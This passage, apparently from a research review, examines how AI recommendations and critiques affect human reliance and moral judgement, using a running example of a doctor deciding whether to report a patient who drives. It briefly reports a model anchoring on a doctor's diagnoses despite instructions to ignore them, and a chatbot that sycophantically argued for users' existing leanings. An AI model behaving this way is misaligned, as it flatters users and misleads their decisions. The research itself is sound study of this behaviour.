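The weight of advice can't show whether critiques do better, because the formula needs a number for the advice. Even with numerical advice, it fails when the advice equals the first judgement, because it then divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded about 2% of answers for that reason. A critique that names no answer gives the formula no number at all. If the doctor moves from 3 to 4.2 after the objection about road users, she has moved 1.2 points, but there is no recommended rating to measure that against. She might instead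 leave her rating at 3 and ring the patient to ask whether a colleague could drive him to work. The scale would record no change, even though that may be the best response to the critique.

A researcher could fill the gap with a differential critic's hidden plan. This would measure how far the doctor moved towards an answer she never saw, which is interesting but isn't the same as taking advice.

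### Advice first or judgement first

The formula also fails when people see the advice before forming a view, because they have made no first judgement. Researchers can instead compare the final answers of different groups, or collect the independent judgement on another day. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the second method. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Accuracy improved overall, but the rate at which bad AI advice overturned a correct earlier assessment was about 7%.

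Studies of AI advice rarely show people the advice before they judge. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had people judge first and then see the advice, and only four showed the advice first (some did both). Everyday software often shows the advice first. Search engines put an AI summary at the top of the page, and someone who asks a chatbot what to do may not have formed a judgement yet.

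Seeing advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake suspended judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money depended on the answer, participants who saw the advice still suspended judgement only 7% of the time, though they became more willing to overrule the AI. The doctor may be right to remain unsure for now, because she could still ask the patient how his last seizure began, or what he would do if she reported him. A confident recommendation makes those questions seem unnecessary.

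Advice-first designs also take away some of the value of agreement. If the doctor reads "report him", goes back over the case and agrees, she may feel that she and the assistant reached the same conclusion separately, when its recommendation guided her judgement. Koehler and Beauregard call this an "illusion of confirmation" in the title of a 2006 paper on exposure to another person's hypothesis.

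Experiments that vary only the order of information mostly find that an answer has more influence when people see it first. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw an anchor either before or after some background information and then made an estimate. On an index where 0 means an answer at the anchor and 1 means an answer as far from the anchor as the truth is, the average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. The anchor still influenced people who had already read the information, but less. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary similarly changed people's ratings more when they read it before user reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

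Participants in both experiments read the information in a different order, but they did not commit to their own judgement before seeing the advice. Participants in the most relevant trial were asked to do so.

### A first or second opinion in diagnosis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 as either a first or a second opinion. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Doctors in the first-opinion group could see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others wrote their own answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and could then revise them.

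Doctors scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI, so doctors did better with it in either order. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.026).

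This result suggests that judging first is not always better. The AI working alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, and numerically slightly higher. Moving towards the advice helps when it is that good, but would have hurt if the AI had been worse than the doctors. The result therefore depends on the quality of the advice as well as on the order, and for a moral decision nobody can look up that quality in advance.

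The trial also found unexpected anchoring in the AI itself. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. In the second-opinion group, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, in 48% of cases, against 3% in the first-opinion group. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the model even though the model had been instructed to disregard it. Doctors in the first-opinion group, who could see the AI's list first, nearly always gave at least one diagnosis that wasn't on it, so they were not simply copying.

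A critiquing system always receives the user's decision, so it may critique the doctor's silence more gently than it would for someone undecided. A designer can reduce this risk by running the model twice. The first run gets only the facts of the case and stores its assessment, and the second compares that assessment with the doctor's decision. This makes the system a differential critic, but at least her decision would not have influenced its hidden preference.

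### Following the right amount of advice, but the wrong advice

In an older experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw an algorithm's assessment together with the case. The other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the assessment. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found two differences that had offset each other.

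They divide the score that people lose into two parts. *R* is the best score that anyone could expect by choosing ideally, case by case, between their own answer and the AI's. *R*<sup>m</sup> is the best score open to someone who follows the AI as often as the participant did, but picks the ideal cases in which to do it. *B* is the participant's actual score. Δ is the gap between *R* and the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Then

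reliance loss = (*R* − *R*<sup>m</sup>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*<sup>m</sup> − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a doctor and an assistant disagree about ten yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right about six of them. An ideal chooser would score 10 and someone who always followed the assistant would score 6, so Δ is 4.

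| | Sees the advice first | Judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Times she follows the assistant | 8 | 6 |
| Times it was right when she followed it | 5 | 4 |
| Her score (*B*) | 6 | 6 |
| Best score at that rate of following (*R*<sup>m</sup>) | 8 | 10 |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.5 | 1 |

When she judges first, she follows the assistant exactly as often as she should, but she gains nothing because she is worse at choosing when to follow it. The example exaggerates Guo and colleagues' finding that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

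Making the doctor decide first may stop her from agreeing with the assistant out of habit, but it gives her no new way to tell a sound objection from a weak one. She needs something in the advice itself to do that, such as the passage of GMC guidance that an objection relies on. Researchers have several other measures of over-reliance and under-reliance, but most of them also require knowing which advice was right.

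### Defending a decision already made

By the time a person receives a critique, they already have a judgement to defend. The doctor has weighed the case, decided to stay silent and written down why, and because of egocentric discounting she will probably give the critique less weight than it deserves. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people revising their beliefs sometimes give their earlier opinion too much weight and sometimes too little, but studies of advice consistently find that they give it too much.

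People who discount an AI's advice can lose the benefit of a good system. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to the radiologists giving the output too little weight.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who had already made a first judgement still revised it after seeing the AI's second opinion. They improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. Still, they scored lower on those items, and some of them may have been too reluctant to change their first answers. The AI also tended to repeat the doctors' answers, which would lower the scores too, and the trial doesn't show which explanation is right.

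Participants in an experiment can easily change an estimate, since they have told nobody their first one and no one will ask about it. The doctor could be much more committed to her decision. If she has written "decided not to report" in the record and then reverses the decision, a colleague may see that she changed her mind. Promising the patient silence would commit her further. So people may resist a critique of a real moral decision more strongly than the laboratory figures suggest. Experiments that offer advice after a first choice in a moral dilemma are closer to the doctor's situation, though their participants have made no promises either.

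Resistance to a recommendation isn't always defensiveness. The doctor knows her patient and the assistant doesn't, so it may be sensible for her to give its advice little weight. But having a good reason to hold firm can feel the same to her as being reluctant to back down.

A designer can at least keep the clinician's initial commitment small. The system could ask her for a provisional view and her main reason while the patient is still in the room, and keep her answer out of the medical record until she has read the critique. She would then have thought for herself first, but would have little to retract if she changed her mind.

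### Order and content are separate choices

People can easily mistake the benefits of deciding first for benefits of critique. A recommendation can also come after a first judgement, as a second opinion in medicine does, and a system can raise considerations before a decision without recommending an answer.

| | Before the person judges | After the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Names an answer | "Report him" | "I would have reported him" |
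| Names no answer | "Consider other road users" | "Your reasons leave out other road users" |

Most comparisons between the modes set the top left cell of this table against the bottom right, and so change two things at once. Reicherts and colleagues' investment assistants differed in this way, since only ExtendAI made people write out a plan before it responded. Everett and colleagues varied the order but gave doctors in both groups access to a critique of their diagnoses. Their trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of order, but almost no evidence about whether critique adds any benefit.

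To compare how recommendations and critiques change moral judgements, a researcher would have everyone judge first, then give one group a reasoned recommendation and another a critique with no verdict. The researcher should ask a third group only to reconsider, because a second look can change people's minds without an AI's help.

There is some reason to expect the content to matter. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found in two studies that anchoring weakened when people considered the opposite by looking for reasons the anchor might be wrong. This fits the selective accessibility account, since the exercise brings to mind facts that the anchor had led people to overlook. Their anchors were numbers, but a person's own first decision can act as an anchor too. A critic that asks the doctor for the best argument against her silence gives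 her the same exercise, unlike a second opinion that only says "I would have reported him."

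## Whether critique makes people rely on AI at the right times

Considering the opposite helps the doctor only if she then changes her mind when she was wrong and not when she was right. Weight of advice can't show whether she does, because it measures how far people move toward the advice, not whether they should have moved. When a question has a known answer, researchers can count right and wrong changes of mind separately.

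### Good and bad switches

Suppose people answer a question before seeing the AI's answer. They can then make a good switch, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, or a bad switch, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Let *a* be the share of chances for a good switch that people take, and *b* the same share for bad switches. Perfectly calibrated reliance means *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure reliance this way, under the names "relative AI reliance" for *a* and "relative self-reliance" for 1 − *b*.

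Cruder measures can mislead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", or how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. This measure counts good and bad switches together. Another common measure counts over-reliance whenever the AI's advice and the person's final answer are both wrong, even if the person had already given the wrong answer on their own.

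*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate both switching rates. Its 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion shown.

| | Stayed right | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (1,674 answers) | 1,131 | 62 | 200 | 281 |
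| AI wrong (486 answers) | 109 | 94 | 19 | 264 |

Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice in 200 of 481 cases, so *a* was 42%. They abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 94 of 203 cases, so *b* was about 46%. They followed bad advice at least as readily as good advice. Their accuracy still rose from 65% to 68%, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. The cruder measure would put over-reliance at 74%, but participants had made most of those errors before they saw the AI's suggestion.

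### When it pays to be harder to persuade

For a question with two possible answers, the switching rates determine how much the AI helps. Let *p* be the person's accuracy alone and *q* the AI's, and assume for now that their errors are independent. The person gains whenever she is wrong, the AI is right and she switches. She loses whenever she is right, the AI is wrong and she switches. So

final accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qa* − *p*(1 − *q*)*b*

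Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions such as whether a blackout was a seizure. With a recommending assistant, she makes 70% of the possible good switches (from a wrong answer to the right one) and 30% of the possible bad ones (from right to wrong). With a critiquing assistant, she is harder to persuade, so she makes only 50% of the good switches but also only 10% of the bad ones.

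| | Recommendation | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 85% of the time | 0.8 + 0.119 − 0.036 = 0.883 | 0.8 + 0.085 − 0.012 = 0.873 |
| AI right 60% of the time | 0.8 + 0.084 − 0.096 = 0.788 | 0.8 + 0.060 − 0.032 = 0.828 |

Recommendation scores one point higher than critique with the better AI but four points lower with the worse AI, where the doctor would have done better without an assistant.

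In this example, critique lowers both switching rates by 0.2, so the advantage of recommendation is 0.2 × [(1 − *p*)*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to 0.2 × (*q* − *p*). Recommendation does better exactly when the AI is more accurate than the person. If critique lowered *b* by 0.2 but *a* by only 0.1, the AI would have to be right more than about 89% of the time for recommendation to do better.

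People and AI systems often find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants working alone were right on 71% of the answers the AI got right and 42% of those it got wrong. Correlated errors leave fewer disagreements, and the AI can only help when the two disagree. If the doctor and the better AI are both wrong 9% of the time, instead of the 3% that independence implies, recommendation gives 0.859 and critique 0.849. Both are 2.4 points lower than under independence, so the gap between them stays the same. If critique lowered *b* more than *a*, correlation would shift the comparison towards recommendation, because critique would have fewer bad switches to prevent. The shift would be towards critique if it lowered *a* more.

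The formula leaves out the effect of agreement on confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems. They missed only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they started out right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

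A critic that reads the user's decision first may create this false confirmation itself. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on a range of economic and social choices, then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Instructing the chatbot to criticise might reduce the imbalance. If that doesn't work, a sycophantic critic will repeat the doctor's errors, and she will miss good switches even if she is willing to change her mind.

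### One AI in three roles

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the content of AI assistance changes how people rely on it when everyone decides before seeing it. In the study, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For each item, they chose a category, saw the AI's contribution and then gave a final answer.

The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser showed the words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely, without choosing between them. Even when the AI agreed with the participant, the devil's advocate highlighted only words against the participant's choice and pointed to one alternative.

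People working alone got about 80% of the items right in a pilot. Ma and colleagues therefore built one AI that was more accurate than that (90%) and one that was less accurate (65%), and told participants how accurate their AI was.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyser, though significantly so only against the devil's advocate |
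| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Lower with the analyser and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance, whatever the quality of the AI. The accuracy results also fit the formula fairly well, because direct recommendation did best when the AI was better than the people but had no such advantage when the AI was worse.

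The evidence on over-reliance is weaker for the good AI than for the poor one. The good AI was right on 90% of the 20 news items, so the evidence for it comes from only the two items it got wrong. Each of the six groups also had only 20-odd people.

Even with the poor AI, the devil's advocate led to less accurate answers than the analyser. One likely reason is that it objected whatever the participant answered, so its objections gave little information about whether the answer was right. Participants were right about four times in five, so about four in five of its objections were to right answers. A critic that objects only when its own answer differs would do better with a good AI. In a two-option version of the task with independent errors, 69% of such a critic's objections would be justified if the AI were right 90% of the time, but only 32% if it were right 65% of the time. *Beyond Recommender*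 did not test such a critic, so its results are evidence about automatic opposition more than about critique.

Participants were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however good the AI was. If a hospital adopted one, doctors might switch it off.

Devil's advocates have a better record in human groups. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe a similar advantage over groups that receive expert advice without conflict. They also report this advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

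A human devil's advocate can build an argument, answer replies and drop a weak point, whereas the AI in Ma and colleagues' *Beyond Recommender* could only highlight words. That difference probably matters, and a language model is closer to the human. De Dreu and Weingart also mention research by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams decided better when members disagreed before the discussion started. An objection may be more useful from someone who believes it than from someone playing a part, and an AI critic with its own assessment of the case is closer to someone who believes the objection.

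### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think at the moment of decision, for instance by having them answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time.

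Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people.

When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people without any AI did so 49% of the time. Over-reliance on the AI in choosing an ingredient fell from 64% to 48%.

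Across all the questions, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Judging by the averages, this is because it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong but lowered it by roughly five on the rest. Forcing had made people less willing to follow the AI in general, as in the invented critique example, rather than better at spotting its mistakes.

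The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting half a minute, so a delay alone may provide part of critique mode's benefit.

The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%, while the others' fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The people who gained most liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least, so a hospital that chose its assistant by user satisfaction could easily pick one that protects less well against the AI's mistakes.

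Later experiments have had mixed results. One of the designs tested in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is close to a critique. Participants decided first, and the AI then explained why its own choice was better than theirs. They over-relied on the AI about as often as people who got an ordinary one-sided explanation. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive, which may have cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

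In the doctor's case, a tailored objection could therefore raise *b* as well as *a*. It can directly address her worry about her patient's honesty, whether or not the assistant's conclusion is right.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that asked people to check the plans and drafts an AI produced for writing tasks. People who got a prompt about the AI's assumptions detected errors more accurately than people who got a "what if" prompt. Neither prompt, nor the two together, was significantly better than no prompt.

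Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which various interventions had positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. They list cognitive forcing among the interventions with positive effects. But 20 of their 22 studies recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. A doctor who has known her patient for years may react differently from a paid participant looking at pictures of food.

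People also need something to check the advice against. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they opened the documents less often when the AI also gave a plain-language explanation. So a doctor may not read the GMC guidance that a critic quotes if there is a fluent summary beside it.

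### Questions instead of explanations

A critic can also phrase its explanation as a question. It can ask whether a headache really implies flu, instead of stating "He has the flu because he has a headache". *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people who judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Questions helped them recognise flawed statements better than either no feedback or ordinary explanations from a system that was always correct.

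That is encouraging for critique, and the subject matter is closer to moral argument than meals or news categories are. But the system was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether a misleading question would have led people to the wrong answer. For example, "Are you sure he would hide his seizures?" could unsettle a doctor who has excellent reasons to be sure.

Chen and colleagues also tried AI-generated questions and found no significant gain in accuracy, though showing how confident the AI was did improve accuracy significantly. With 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from questions. Their questions also differed in timing and target from Danry and colleagues', asking people to reflect on a suggestion they had already seen rather than pointing at a particular step in an argument. Of the six designs in Chen and colleagues' study, the one with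 questions gave people the most information to process.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) draws on Socratic teaching to sort questions by what they probe, such as assumptions, reasons or implications. The researchers have not yet tested which kinds work. For the doctor, a question about one assumption ("What has he told you that makes you expect this?") seems more likely to help than a general request to reflect.

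### Designs that mix the modes

In Tim Miller's evaluative AI, the person picks a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it, so the system doesn't have to choose between recommending and objecting. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* argues that people will then rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, also known as *From Evidence to Decision*, built a working version for a task in which people judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. The system gave each feature *x* of the house a weight of evidence for each hypothesis *h*:

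woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

If 60% of high-priced houses are well built and 20% of the others are, good construction has a weight of log 3 in favour of a high price. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and a negative weight counts against a high price. Participants saw the weights for all three price levels but not the system's prediction. They made better decisions and over-relied on the system less than with recommendations, but under-relied on it slightly more.

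The less favourable test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. It scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. People who saw only a recommendation averaged 0.173, people with no AI 0.200, and people with evaluative AI 0.230. These differences were not statistically significant, and they don't suggest that evaluative AI helped. People using it also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those who saw only a recommendation.

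The results may conflict because the German experiment required more effort. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence on the screen, for six features. In the German experiment, people had to click to see the evidence, for 20 features, and only 63% opened both sides every time. Letting users choose what to look at is a selling point of evaluative AI, but it also lets busy users skip the evidence entirely.

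A version for moral decisions would also lack the data the formula requires. Calculating how common a feature is when the hypothesis is true takes records of past cases with known answers, but cases can be labelled "it was right to report" only by someone's opinion. The system could weigh evidence that the patient will have another seizure, but it could only list the considerations for and against reporting him and leave the doctor to weigh them.

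Another design, proposed in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), shows an argument against the AI's prediction beside the argument for it. According to Fischer and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues found that evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve physicians' accuracy, though the physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions. This rise in confidence without a similar rise in accuracy suggests that showing both sides may not help people rely on AI at the right times.

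In *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, Iannuccilli applies the idea to a hospital with too few intensive-care beds. The user writes down her first thoughts and then sees three options, linked to fairness, efficiency and human value, with the consequences of each. She must give her moral reasons and wait for a countdown to finish before she can submit them, and she can start again before confirming. The interface is simulated and was not tested with participants, so it illustrates a possible design but doesn't show whether anyone would decide better with it.

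In a third design, the person decides first, the assistant critiques the decision, and it gives a recommendation only on request. After dealing with the objections, the doctor could press a button to see what the assistant would do. The button, like critique offered only on request, does little for people who don't doubt themselves.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a system could change roles with its own confidence, recommending when it is likely to be right and analysing when it isn't. This fits the formula, provided that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. For a moral decision, the system could also change roles by question. The assistant should tell the doctor that her patient may not drive for 12 months after a seizure, because it can quote the rule. It should critique her reasoning about whether his trust outweighs the risk to other people.

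### When a plain recommendation is better

Suppose the patient mentions at the end of his appointment that he blacked out at the wheel this morning, then picks up his car keys. The doctor needs an assistant that immediately tells her to stop him from driving. If it asked for her provisional view first, or made her wait for a countdown as Iannuccilli's design does, he could be on the road before she saw the advice. In an emergency, delay puts other people at risk, so a fast answer that is usually right can be better than a slower one that is right a little more often.

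Critique also requires the person to make a decision first. A trainee in her first week may not know the rules on epilepsy and driving, so if the system makes her decide first, she will guess and then be inclined to defend her guess. With the invented switching rates from before, a trainee who is right half the time and has an AI that is right 85% of the time would be right 77.5% of the time with recommendations and 70.5% with critiques. If she followed the AI every time, she would be right 85% of the time.

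Novices also have trouble noticing when the AI is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, weak teams tended to rely on the AI too much and strong teams too little, while teams in the middle had the best balance. So a trainee should get the recommendation together with its source, and someone more senior should know that the trainee relied on it.

Simply recommending a decision also makes sense when the adviser is known to be better than the user. In *To Trust or to Think*, the AI's top suggestion was right 75% of the time, but people who could see it with an explanation chose the best replacement only 35% of the time. Copying the AI's suggestion every time would have more than doubled their score. Experts can be even less likely to follow correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI was correct and labelled an answer or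 highlighted the relevant text, the tutors made more mistakes than the public did.

"Known" here means that someone has tested the AI on questions of the same kind, against answers the user would accept. The doctor cannot judge from a record of correct diagnoses how well the system balances a patient's trust against a cyclist's safety.

### Reliance without an answer key

Every measure in this section requires knowing the right answer. Raees and Papangelis set out eight possible cases, depending on whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are each right or wrong. Without knowing the right answer, a researcher watching a two-option decision can distinguish only four patterns, based on whether the person and the AI agreed at first and whether the person then changed her answer. If the doctor disagreed with the assistant and then adopted its view, the switch could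 have been good or bad.

A panel of ethicists could supply an answer key, as Meier and colleagues' ethicists did for METHAD, but *a* and *b* would then measure whether the AI moves people towards the panel's answers. That is useful to a hospital that has adopted the panel's view as policy, though calling every movement away from those answers over-reliance would be misleading.

Scoring the reasons is more promising than scoring the verdict. Researchers could plant errors in some of the critiques, such as a misquoted GMC rule or a seizure risk ten times too high, and count how often doctors accept them. They could also include sound objections and count how often doctors reject them. Danry and colleagues' experiment shows that logic can be scored too, because people can agree that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises while disagreeing about whether it is true.

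Researchers can also measure how much it matters which side the AI argues for. Suppose they randomly assign doctors a critic that argues for reporting or one that argues for silence, with equally good arguments. If 70% report after the first critic and 40% after the second, the choice of critic changed the reporting rate by 30 percentage points. Whichever decision is right, doctors made it less often with one of the critics. A small difference would not prove that doctors were using the critic well, since doctors who ignored every argument would show no difference. Combining the two methods would give a better test. Doctors with calibrated reliance would take a sound objection seriously and reject one with a false premise, whichever side it supported.

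## How AI advice and AI questioning change moral judgements

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people's moral judgements depend on which side an AI argues for. They ran the test in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They first asked the chatbot, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

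In trolley dilemmas, most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger off the bridge. ChatGPT's advice reversed the majority view on pushing. Of the participants who read its argument for pushing, 63% thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. When the researchers attributed the same texts to an unnamed moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also changed participants' judgements about hitting the switch.

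Participants underestimated how much the advice influenced them. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups' judgements without it should have been roughly the same. Instead, the judgements people said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers dropped everyone who could not later say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, but it removes the people most likely to have ignored the text, so the effect on everyone recruited was probably smaller. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much either answer changed what people would have said without it.

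*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again affected decisions much as an expert's did, but it did not change every decision, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

### Whether reasons matter

The arguments in ChatGPT's answers might have been what persuaded people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, deleted the arguments from half the transcripts, leaving only the sentence with the verdict. In this experiment, from May 2023, 1,269 people read one of the transcripts and then judged the bridge dilemma. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

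| Named adviser and advice | With an argument | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser: don't push | 18% | 19% |

Adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice did not make people significantly more likely to follow it, although those who followed the advice found it more plausible with an argument than without one (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suspect that a dilemma is so uncomfortable that people welcome any way out of it.

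If people discounted advice mainly because they can't see the adviser's reasons, the full answers should have persuaded more people. A doctor who is torn about her patient might likewise readily accept an unexplained "report him" because it ends her discomfort.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found that the reasons given with an AI's answer matter a great deal. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which participants hear other people give the same wrong answer before answering themselves. Their 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. For 12 of these, everyone outside the control group first heard an answer that went against common moral norms. One group heard it from actors on a video call, another from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, and a third from the same voice with a sentence or two of moral reasoning added. The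 "AI" was a set of recordings that an assistant played.

On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the human group. The AI that gave reasons had a clearly stronger effect than the one that didn't, and its effect did not differ significantly from the human group's. It may also have changed more minds than the group did. Participants wrote down a private answer each time, and their spoken answers differed from their written ones 56% of the time with the human group, compared with 3% with the AI that gave reasons.

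The index is hard to interpret. It measures the distance from answers "predicted" from the control group, but the scripted answers were supposed to contradict that group, so a small distance could mean resistance rather than conformity. But the interviews support the researchers' reading. Participants who had heard only verdicts called the AI a soulless machine or guessed that it was under-trained, while some who had heard its reasons described it as a guide.

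Krügel and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about a single piece of advice than Venerina and colleagues', because it came from a sample nearly eight times as large and a plain yes-or-no measure. Repetition may explain why the two results differ. People can take one unexplained verdict for expertise, but they are likely to think an assistant is faulty if it contradicts common morality a dozen times without giving reasons. A doctor who consults an assistant every week is closer to the situation of repeated advice, so reasons may matter more to her than they did to people answering one question about a trolley.

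### Advice against a decision already made

In both of these experiments, people received the advice before giving a verdict. Wolff (2026) reversed the order in the fourth study of *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. The 356 participants first chose what to do in the switch and bridge dilemmas and in two everyday ones, about a neighbour and a homeless man. They then read two sentences of advice, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant, and said whether they would decide the same way again.

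Most people kept their decision. Of 569 decisions that met with opposing advice, participants changed 85, or 15%.

| Advice against the first choice | Changed after AI advice | Changed after human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Act altruistically | 24.5% | 34.6% |
| Act in your own interest | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Don't sacrifice the one person | 16.7% | 23.4% |
| Sacrifice one to save five | 7.5% | 10.0% |
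| All opposing advice | 13.1% | 16.7% |

The difference between the AI and the human adviser was not statistically significant. The direction of the advice mattered more. About a quarter of people accepted advice to be altruistic or to refuse the sacrifice, while a tenth accepted the opposite advice. Wolff suggests that people change their minds more easily when the advice brings them back to a social norm. But those who first chose the selfish or the sacrificing option were always in the minority, and may just have been less sure of their choice. Some would also have changed their minds anyway. By Wolff's estimates, about 7% of selfish choices changed even when the advice supported them.

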